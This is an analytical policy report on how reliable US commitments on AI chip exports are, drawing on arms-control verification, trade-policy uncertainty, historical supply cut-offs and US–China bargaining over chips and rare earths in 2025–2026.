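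The American exit from the INF Treaty is much weaker evidence about American reliability than the 2018 exit, because most governments would leave a treaty they believed their partner was breaking. Schmidt expects the perceived legitimacy of a withdrawal to affect how others respond, although he can't show this with his data. The United States and Russia still extended New START eighteen months after the INF exit. But within weeks of leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned, and in 2025 Russia dropped the moratorium on deploying such missiles that it had announced after the treaty ended.

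New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though the treaty had no clause that allowed suspension. Both governments said they would keep to the limits anyway. Neither country withdrew, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 at the end of the one extension it permitted.

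Moscow had offered to observe New START's limits for another year and says Washington never replied, according to the Croatian news site Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September a Kremlin spokesman was still saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

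Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits when it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are believed to have more than 5,000 each. That objection does not depend on whether the United States keeps its promises. Salib makes a similar argument about a deal to slow AI development.

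### Inspections that reveal too much

Even when two states both want to limit arms, they often fail to reach an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war or an arms race.

In a simplified version of their model, one state might secretly build a banned weapon. Each attempt costs it *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be what the state gains from having the weapon, compared with the punishment for cheating, and let *S* be the most that the other side could offer it for complying. Ignoring the discount on future gains, the state will comply if

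[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward for honesty multiplied by the chance of losing it. A state loses the reward if monitoring detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapon becomes known.

With invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 30, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 5, so monitoring has to catch at least 37.5 per cent of failed attempts. If the state can arm faster, so that λ increases to 0.3, the minimum rises to about 71 per cent.

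Too much monitoring can also undermine an agreement. The more the inspecting state learns, the better it would do in a conflict, and at some point it would rather use that advantage than keep the agreement. If that point comes when τ reaches 0.5, a deal is possible with the slower weapon but not with the faster one, because inspections strict enough to deter cheating on the faster one would be too dangerous to allow.

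Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the office that handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections if they had not threatened the regime.

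The great powers were able to limit large warships between the world wars because spies and newspapers could count the ships without inspections. They failed to limit air forces because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos without inspections, which allowed the first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles in 1972.

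The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The final treaty avoided this problem by allowing much narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, American inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

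Data centres look more like aircraft factories than battleships, because the same chips can train a banned model or run an online shop, and one building may hold a company's trade secrets alongside a government's military work. China might refuse to let American inspectors into such a building for fear of what they would learn, even if it did not expect the United States to leave the agreement. It could have the same fear about inspectors from a country that had never changed its chip rules.

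## What does trade show about unstable rules and unreliable suppliers?

Trade offers far more evidence than arms control, which has only a handful of cases, each with its own complications. Firms are always deciding whether to invest in business that depends on another country's rules, and customs records show what they did. There is strong evidence that firms hold back from investing when they think the rules may get worse. There is weaker evidence that buyers abandon a supplier that has let them down. Some have done so, but slowly, and usually for other reasons as well.

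### The value of waiting

Suppose an Indian company can spend $100 million on a data centre that will need a steady supply of American chips. It can buy the chips freely today, but it sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will tighten its rules next year. If the company builds now, it earns $12 million in the first year. Its later profits will be worth $140 million if the rules stay the same and $30 million if they tighten. (All these numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest.)

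Building now brings an average profit of 12 + 0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 30 − 100 = $19 million. If the company waits a year and builds only if the rules have not tightened, it gives up the first year's $12 million but avoids owning a data centre that loses money. Its average profit is then 0.7 × (140 − 100) = $28 million, so it waits.

The company hesitates because its later profits are uncertain. If it knew they would be $107 million, the average in the uncertain case, it would build at once.

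| Later profits | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million or $30 million ($107 million on average) | $19 million | $28 million |
| $107 million for certain | $19 million | $7 million |

Waiting costs the company $12 million but saves it $70 million if the rules tighten, so it should wait whenever the chance of tightening is above 12/70, or about 17 per cent. The chance of loosening does not affect this decision, because the company would then build whether or not it had waited. A government that loosens its rules as often as it tightens them can therefore still discourage investment.

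The company has a reason to wait only if it can't get its money back. If the data centre would still be worth more than $60 million after a tightening, perhaps because another firm would buy it, the company would build straight away.

### China's yearly vote in Congress

The best-known evidence that firms behave like this comes from China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Since 1980 the United States had charged the same low tariffs on Chinese goods as on those of most other trading partners, but this treatment had to be renewed every year. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress voted annually on whether to revoke it, and the House of Representatives voted to do so three times. In 2000 the average tariff was 4 per cent, and it would have risen to 31 per cent if the treatment had been revoked. Joining the WTO ended the yearly threat but hardly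 changed the actual tariffs on Chinese goods.

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this episode to separate the effect of fearing higher tariffs from the effect of the tariffs themselves. They compared thousands of products, some of which faced a much greater threat than others. Chinese exports to the United States grew faster between 2000 and 2005 in the industries that had faced the greater threat. The effect appeared only in industries where exporters have to spend money they can't recover before they can sell, as the theory of waiting predicts. It remained after Handley and Limão controlled for changes in American demand and Chinese production.

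They estimate that removing the threat raised China's exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38 per cent, roughly a third of the growth in those years. The uncertainty had hurt American consumers as much as a permanent tariff increase of 13 percentage points would have. A large part of the effect came from narrowing the range of possible tariffs around the same average, as in the move from the first row of the table to the second.

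Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, agree that uncertainty held back Chinese exports but think that most of that uncertainty had disappeared before 2001. Trade can take as long as 20 years to complete 90 per cent of its adjustment to a tariff cut. The goods that faced the greatest threat of higher tariffs in the 1990s had also had the largest tariff cuts in 1980, so some of their rapid growth after 2001 could have been a late response to those cuts.

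The model uses trade patterns to estimate how likely exporters thought China was to lose its status in a given year. The probability peaked at 81 per cent in 1981, because the tariff cut had come as a surprise and exporters did not expect it to last. It fell quickly from 1986, rose for a while after Tiananmen, and had fallen to between 5 and 10 per cent by the late 1990s. It fell by less than two more percentage points between 1999 and 2008, so joining the WTO made little difference to exporters' expectations.

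If Handley and Limão are right, a formal commitment can quickly make a policy credible. If Alessandria and colleagues are right, exporters watched Washington renew the low tariffs each year and mostly came to trust them before any permanent commitment existed. The US decision to let China buy H200s would then start with little credibility and gain it slowly, whatever the two governments signed. In both accounts, though, uncertainty holds back trade. In Alessandria and colleagues' model, exports had completed only a third of their growth by 1985, but would have completed about 90 per cent if firms had known the tariff cut was permanent.

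Firms can also be slow to lose trust. In a draft of *Trade War and Peace*, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2024) find that importers did not anticipate the US–China trade war before 2018 and at first expected it to end quickly. They began to expect a much longer trade war only after 2020.

The tariff changes of 2025 are harder to learn from, because tariffs rose sharply and became less predictable at the same time. The estimates also mostly concern share prices. Yilmazkuday (2025), as reported in *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025), found that a one-standard-deviation rise in either tariffs or uncertainty about trade policy lowers the main American share indices by 7.3 to 10.1 per cent in the long run. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) examines the March 2025 market fall and finds the largest direct effect on technology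 shares, relative to utilities. Neither result shows how much firms cut back on building or shipping, so the older work on China is a better guide to investment.

### Three months without soybeans

President Nixon stopped American soybean exports in June 1973. Peru's anchovy catch, an important source of protein for animal feed, had collapsed, and the rush to replace it with soybeans had driven up prices while Nixon was trying to control inflation. He lifted the embargo by 1 October, once it was clear that the American harvest would be large. The embargo still alarmed Japan, because American farmers grew about 70 per cent of the world's soybeans and met 90 per cent of Japan's needs, and the administration had cancelled contracts without consulting the Japanese government (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025, *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences*).

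Japan responded by helping to fund a competing supplier, Brazil. Its new aid agency, JICA, supported soybean farming in the Cerrado, a savannah with soils so poor that few people had thought large-scale farming possible there. According to JICA's *Transformed Brazil as a Large Agricultural Country*, the two governments jointly financed the main programme, which lasted about 20 years and cost 68.4 billion yen. The Cerrado now produces over 60 per cent of Brazil's soybeans. Brazil overtook the United States as a soybean exporter in 2013 and exported more than twice as much as the United States in 2024.

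The embargo explains only part of this shift, since Brazil took forty years to overtake the United States. According to Lucena (2023), the joint programme did not start until 1979, and Japan's interest came from the oil crisis and rising grain prices. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists the embargo fifth among the reasons for Brazil's success, after Brazilian research that bred soybeans suited to the tropics. Chinese demand also mattered a great deal, since China now accounts for about 60 per cent of the world's soybean imports. Japan still gets most of its soybeans from the United States.

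The embargo probably made Japan more willing to pay for a second source, and that may have sped up Brazil's expansion. But Brazil had plenty of land and good scientists, and would have become a serious competitor anyway.

By 2018 soybean buyers had a large alternative to American supply and could switch much faster. When China imposed a 25 per cent tariff on American soybeans in that year's trade war, the American share of its soybean purchases fell to 18 per cent. The episode shows how quickly a buyer can switch when another supplier is available, but it isn't evidence of whether China trusted American supply, because China imposed the tariff itself.

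### The closed order book

Nuclear fuel resembles chips more closely than soybeans do. Most reactors need enriched uranium, which has had its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction raised from 0.7 to about 3 per cent. Until the early 1970s, only the US government supplied enrichment to the non-communist world.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American uranium enrichment plants, began to require customers to order eight years in advance and pay heavy penalties if they cancelled. In mid-1974 it stopped taking orders because it had sold all the plants' capacity. By then it had signed fixed contracts to supply 166,000 megawatts of reactors, a quarter of them foreign. Requests to supply another 91,000 megawatts, more than four-fifths of it foreign, remained unfilled. Nixon promised that the United States would honour a further 27 conditional contracts "in any event",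 but by the end of 1977 customers had given up 25 of them, in some cases because they had obtained a firm American contract instead.

Neff and Jacoby (1979) conclude in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* that these events damaged customers' confidence in the United States as a long-term supplier. Even a procedural change caused alarm in March 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to examine sensitive exports more closely, which delayed licences. West Germany's research minister called this an "export ban" and said it underlined "the need to become as independent as possible from foreign energy sources".

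*Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), a study for Congress, reports that the American share of the market had fallen to 60 per cent by 1983. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986) reports that the programme had lost 20 contracts since 1979, worth more than $5 billion. Eighteen of them involved West German, Spanish, Swedish or Swiss customers.

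But Europeans were already looking for alternatives before the US order book closed in 1974. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, and the French-led Eurodif followed in 1972. European utilities also started signing contracts with the Soviet Union in 1970. Neff and Jacoby trace this partly to commercial rivalry, since European firms that wanted to export reactors disliked relying on the United States for the fuel. The events of 1974 probably sped up this move towards independence.

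Price was another reason for customers to leave. In 1983 the United States charged $140 for a unit of enrichment that cost between $100 and $120 elsewhere, because federal law required the programme to recover its full costs. GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* also attributes lost sales to slow growth in nuclear power and the resale of surplus fuel. According to Montange, the commission had turned customers away largely to make room for other suppliers, though it hoped they would be private American companies. The most advanced private project would not have opened until the early to mid-1980s, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*.

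### India's reactors at Tarapur

In 1978 the United States changed the terms of nuclear agreements it had already signed. India had tested a nuclear device four years earlier, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that contained American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which called for renegotiating existing cooperation agreements. From March 1980, the act also required the regulator to refuse fuel exports to any country that had not opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, although the president could overrule a refusal.

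India had built its Tarapur power station with American help under a 1963 agreement that promised fuel until 1993. It refused to open all its facilities to inspection, and its government told the Parliament of India (1981) that the "new and extraneous considerations" were unacceptable. The US regulator rejected licences for 38 tons of fuel, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). President Carter overruled the regulator in June 1980 and telephoned half a dozen senators to stop the Senate from blocking the sale, according to ThePrint. India was still waiting for one of the two shipments in April 1981.

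France later took over as supplier. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* reports that American officials had favoured this since late 1979, partly because it kept the Soviet Union out. But in 1993 France stopped deliveries too, and some Indian officials suspected that it was trying to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). Changing suppliers had not freed India from the original dispute, because the French government also cared about nuclear proliferation.

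Tarapur is closer to a broken promise between governments than the soybean embargo or the closed order book. India had built its reactors in reliance on an American promise, and Washington then added a condition. American senators thought India had broken faith first, because the United States had told it in 1970 not to use American materials in nuclear explosives. A government that promised chips on condition that the buyer not use them for weapons could easily end up in the same argument.

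Canada treated its customers more harshly. It demanded new conditions on existing uranium contracts and, when Japan and the European buyers resisted, stopped exports in 1977. Japan accepted the conditions within about a year, while the Europeans negotiated a looser interim arrangement. Utilities held large stocks, so no reactors had to shut down, and trade resumed. The customers came back mainly because they had few other places to buy uranium, so their return is poor evidence that they trusted Canada again.

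### Satellites without American parts

In 1998 Congress decided to regulate commercial satellites as weapons. Investigators had accused two American companies of helping China improve its rockets when the companies looked into failed launches. From March 1999 the State Department controlled satellite exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which were much stricter than the Commerce Department's rules. A single controlled American part could bring a foreign-built satellite under ITAR, and China could no longer launch satellites that contained such parts.

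The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without controlled American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". China launched the first, Apstar 6, in 2005. By industry estimates, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s.

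The new rules were only one reason for this decline. The market for large communications satellites collapsed when the telecoms boom ended, and European manufacturers had merged and become stronger competitors. Customers ordered only about twenty such satellites a year, so a few contracts could move market shares by several percentage points. The ITAR-free satellite was also less independent of US suppliers than advertised. Thales Alenia dropped the line in 2013, after American officials found that a US supplier had sold it controlled parts without the required licences. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control the following year, although the restrictions on China stayed.

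The satellite rules were strict but stable. Congress changed them once and then left them largely alone for nearly fifteen years. Customers who bought French satellites were mostly avoiding a burdensome rule, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they trusted American promises. Chip buyers may likewise leave even if American rules never change again, as long as those rules are strict enough and someone else can supply the chips.

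### How far chips are comparable

Buyers can switch suppliers quickly only if a substitute already exists. Alcatel was already building satellites and only had to replace some parts, but even that took about six years. A new enrichment plant took about eight years in the 1970s. A rival to Nvidia would need factories, lithography machines and fast memory that only a few companies can make, and customers willing to rewrite their software. China is trying to do all this. Most other countries can't, whatever they spend on national chip and cloud programmes. They may go on buying American chips long after they have stopped trusting American supply, so Nvidia's market share is a poor measure of American credibility.

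A buyer may not avoid American rules by choosing a chip from another country, because US controls cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, much as ITAR covered French satellites with American parts.

Chips also last longer than nuclear fuel. A reactor needs new fuel about once a year, while a delivered chip works for years, even if it falls behind newer models. A cut-off therefore threatens a buyer's growth more than the services it already runs. The Indian company in the example held back because it needed future deliveries, but a company that can stockpile chips has a reason to buy before the rules tighten. Electric utilities similarly rushed to order enrichment in 1974 for every reactor they might conceivably build. Many of those reactors were never built, and by 1985 the non-communist world had almost twice as much enrichment capacity as it needed.

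AI companies also lose more by waiting. If the Indian company's first-year profit were $25 million instead of $12 million, it would build at once unless it put the chance of tighter rules above 36 per cent. Data centre construction could therefore keep growing quickly under unstable rules, though it might have grown faster under stable ones.

The largest gap in applying trade studies to compute commitments is the difference between firms and governments. A firm deciding whether to build can ask for a higher return for the risk, or share the risk with its supplier through a contract. Neff and Jacoby call ordinary commercial dangers market risks and distinguish them from sovereign risks, which arise when a government changes the terms of trade for political reasons. They point out that no contract between a buyer and a seller can deal with a foreign government that overrides it. The trade studies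 are still directly relevant to a supply commitment, because such a promise is meant to make firms confident enough to build. They are much less help with a cap on training runs, where a government has to judge whether a rival government will keep restraining its own developers.

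## What have the reversals done to bargaining between the United States and China?

The United States and China have kept bargaining throughout the reversals, partly because a government that can lift its restrictions quickly has something to trade. Since mid-2025 they have repeatedly exchanged relief from American technology restrictions for Chinese supplies of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. But each side has mostly offered concessions it can withdraw within weeks, so these deals are weak evidence that either would trust the other to keep a longer commitment.

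### A threat also needs a promise

Pressure works only if the target believes that giving way will end it. Suppose a restriction would do the target harm worth *H*, and the concession that the other state wants would cost it *d*. The target thinks it will suffer the restriction with probability *t* if it refuses and with probability *a* if it complies. It should then comply if

(*t* − *a*)*H* > *d*.

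With invented values of *H* = 10, *d* = 4, *t* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.4, the left-hand side is 5 and the target gives in. If the threatening state then becomes strong enough to make punishment for refusal certain (*t* = 1), but the target also thinks that state will probably return with more demands (*a* = 0.65), the left-hand side falls to 3.5 and the target refuses.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, and that this helps to explain why the United States often fails to coerce much weaker countries. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping the agreements it has extracted and not demanding more from countries that complied.

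In a March 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans read a story set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The story randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region. It also varied whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused the demand and if it gave in.

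Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable by 0.40 points and the assurance less believable by 0.18. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable by 0.34 points, hardly affected the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Military superiority still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

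The experiment put Americans in roughly the position of Chinese officials when Washington restricts chips. The respondents were ordinary citizens considering a scenario about islands, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. Cebul and his co-authors also suspect, but did not test, that assurances are harder to believe when the next demand is likely to resemble the present one. Chip disputes closely resemble one another. If Beijing makes concessions to get one American product back, Washington learns what Beijing might concede for the next.

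Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Whatever a state does to make its threat more credible tends to make its assurance that it won't punish a target that complies less credible. In the introduction to his later book, *When Do Threats Work?*, he gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. It may face several demands at once, so that meeting one doesn't spare it punishment over the others. It may face several states or factions that can each punish it. And a concession may reveal something that invites another threat.

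In the 1980s, South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about their nuclear weapons, so they had little reason to give the weapons up. Libya shows that an assurance can persuade a government to disarm and later prove worthless. The United States and Britain spent months convincing Muammar Gaddafi that he would be safe if he abandoned his nuclear programme, and he agreed in 2003. Eight years later, their air forces helped to overthrow him.

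Assurance theory doesn't apply to every chip control. The October 2022 rules set no condition that China could meet to have them lifted, because their purpose was to deny China the chips. But the US government has used similar controls for bargaining, and a target may find it hard to tell which kind it faces. In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. A month later, after the administration had agreed to license the H20 again, he called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip".

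### Design software for rare earths

China began to require export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. In May the two governments met in Geneva and agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days. American officials expected rare earth exports to resume, and soon accused China of holding up licences. China complained in turn that, the day after the Geneva deal, BIS had warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips.

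Later that month BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers need this software to lay out the billions of transistors in a modern chip, and the three companies supplied most of what Chinese designers used. Negotiators reached an outline deal in London in June. On 27 June China's commerce ministry confirmed that it would approve eligible rare-earth exports and that the United States would cancel some restrictions. BIS withdrew the licence requirement for the software on 2 July.

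This bargaining was fairly successful. The demand was specific, the restriction was new enough that few officials had a stake in keeping it, and relief came within a week of China's confirmation. Pauly recommends separating demands in this way, so that a target gets some relief for a partial concession. As of 5 December 2026, BIS had not reimposed the restriction.

It's less clear who coerced whom. The United States had cut off software and China had held back rare earths, and officials in each country could conclude that their own restriction had made the other side lift its restriction. Both would have learned that a new restriction can be exchanged for something valuable.

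### The truce of November 2025

The next exchange followed the same course on a larger scale. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which restricted companies owned by firms already on its lists. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 245 extra licence applications a year (Federal Register, 2025). That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many suppliers would stop dealing with a restricted customer rather than apply for a licence.

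China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had introduced a series of new restrictions within weeks of trade talks in Madrid. On 9 October China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far, covering five more elements and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the next day, but he and Xi reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October.

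Under the truce, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China suspended its October controls, dropped retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans a year until 2028.

When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the truce, its notice included the legal instructions that would restore the rule on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. A government can usually keep a promise not to reimpose a restriction by doing nothing, but here inaction would bring the restriction back, so China depended on the US government still wanting to renew the suspension when it expired.

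The two leaders agreed to extend the truce during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. BIS filed its extension on 5 November, and China announced matching extensions on 9 November, including a further two-month suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Most of the suspended measures will return in January 2027 unless the governments act again.

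| Measure | Imposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Wider rare-earth and battery controls, October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 US organisations, April 2025 | China | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| Trade and investment bans on certain US companies, April 2025 | China | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
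| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 2024 | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | China | In force |

The first suspension lasted a year and the second will last two months, which could mean that the governments trust each other less. But the second suspension expires soon after the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet in December. Negotiators may have left a longer extension for their leaders to announce.

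### The chips that Beijing discouraged

Nvidia needed China's cooperation as well as American permission to sell its chips there. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in it. In August, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, especially for government work. Howard Lutnick had given China another reason to discourage purchases by saying on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

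Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, mostly before the licence requirement. In the quarter that ended in October, when it could obtain licences again, it sold about $50 million worth. The company said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Beijing at first treated the H200 in much the same way. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month China reportedly approved purchases by a few large companies. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

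On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that those shipments had stopped and that the company planned no more. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Beijing might have blocked the orders, or Nvidia might have wanted to avoid trouble in Washington, days after Jensen Huang had resigned over his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence believes to be a Chinese spy. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the company's new chair as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", which fits either explanation. The halt therefore isn't evidence that China has rejected American supply.

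China's reluctance to buy the H20 is better evidence, since it suggests that looser rules alone were not enough. Chinese officials may have doubted that the licences would last, since Washington had stopped H20 sales only three months earlier. They may also have feared dependence on American chips under any rules, as China had been subsidising its own chip industry on a large scale since 2014. Or they may have been holding out for a better offer. Trump offered China a much better chip four months after Beijing began to discourage purchases of the H20. Nobody outside the two governments can show that discouraging purchases led to the new offer, but it did not prevent it.

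Whatever the motive, Beijing's reluctance made the American concession less useful to Washington, which can't expect much in return for a chip that Chinese officials tell their companies not to buy.

### A new rule in the week of a summit

On 16 November 2026, a week after both sides renewed the truce, BIS released its rule on remote access, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Trump had reportedly approved action against chip diversion on 5 November, for the third time, the same day BIS filed the extension of the truce.

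China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the measures "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry did not say which promise the United States had broken. The White House's list of American commitments in the 2025 truce covers tariffs, shipping and the Affiliates Rule, but does not include a promise to avoid new chip controls. The rule could still have gone against a private understanding or what Chinese officials took to be the spirit of the truce.

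The ministry's wording is weak evidence of a particular grievance, because the ministry had said something very similar a month earlier, when Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It urged Washington then to "earnestly implement the important consensus" between the leaders and to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

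The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They announced no agreement on chips. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). It promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details. Besides their understanding on military AI, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a framework they had announced in May.

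China then renewed a concession instead of retaliating at once. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Chipmakers use all three. A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

Other talks continued. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced the AI incident channel and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A new Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

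Beijing may be patient partly because it doesn't hold Trump responsible for the latest curbs. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Chinese officials blamed divisions within his administration and saw good relations with him as their best protection, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Pauly would call the officials who wanted the curbs potential spoilers, and he argues that a state can make its assurances more believable by showing that it controls such officials. The November rule suggested that Washington did not control them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives China little assurance about what happens after his term ends in January 2029.

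### China's own promises

American officials have similar reasons to doubt China. All four suspended Chinese measures in the table can return within weeks, and the commerce ministry can extend or end the suspensions by issuing a brief notice. It extended the rare-earth suspension in a short statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

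The two governments also seem to have understood the 2025 truce differently. The White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but China suspended only the October measures. Exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements China restricted in April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets (Global Rift newsletter, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Case-by-case licensing lets Chinese officials slow exports without changing any rule, much as it lets BIS refuse an H200 sale.

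A year after the truce, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House could report only that China would "address" American concerns about shortages. Either China had failed to deliver what it promised or the White House had claimed more than China agreed to. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases.

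Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said this slowness was deliberate. "The Chinese have learned their lesson," he told Reuters. "They won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once." He expected China to deliver step by step, which would leave it with something to withhold if Washington became tougher.

The United States has hedged too. Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the same trip to Asia that produced the truce. American officials accepted China's promise to supply rare earths while looking for other sources, just as Chinese officials promoted domestic chips after Washington had agreed to license the H20.

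### Temporary promises or tradable restrictions?

Each government may have learned from the reversals that the other's promises are temporary. Both may also have learned that restrictions can end, which gave them a reason to negotiate. Both effects are possible together, because the damage from an unreliable promise depends on how the other side makes its own concessions in return.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that relief from an American restriction is worth 1 a month to China, and that at the end of each month there is some chance that the restriction returns permanently. In exchange for the relief, China can make a single irreversible concession that leaves it worse off by 10. Or it can issue export licences, which leave it worse off by 0.5 a month, and stop issuing them when the restriction returns.

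| Monthly chance that the restriction returns | Average length of relief | China's gain if it pays once | China's gain if it pays monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 months | 10 | 10 |
| 25 per cent | 4 months | −6 | 2 |

When the American promise is fairly reliable, a single payment and a monthly deal are equally good for China. When it is unreliable, China should refuse the single payment but still accept the monthly deal. Frequent reversals would therefore push the two governments towards small exchanges that either can stop, rather than permanent deals.

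In the exchanges since 2025, the United States has offered suspensions and licences, and China has offered suspensions, licences and yearly purchases. Good evidence supports the second reading. Four of the seven American reversals were concessions, and China could not have bargained for them if Washington had refused to lift any control. The truce has also lasted more than a year, through a spy scandal and a major new chip rule.

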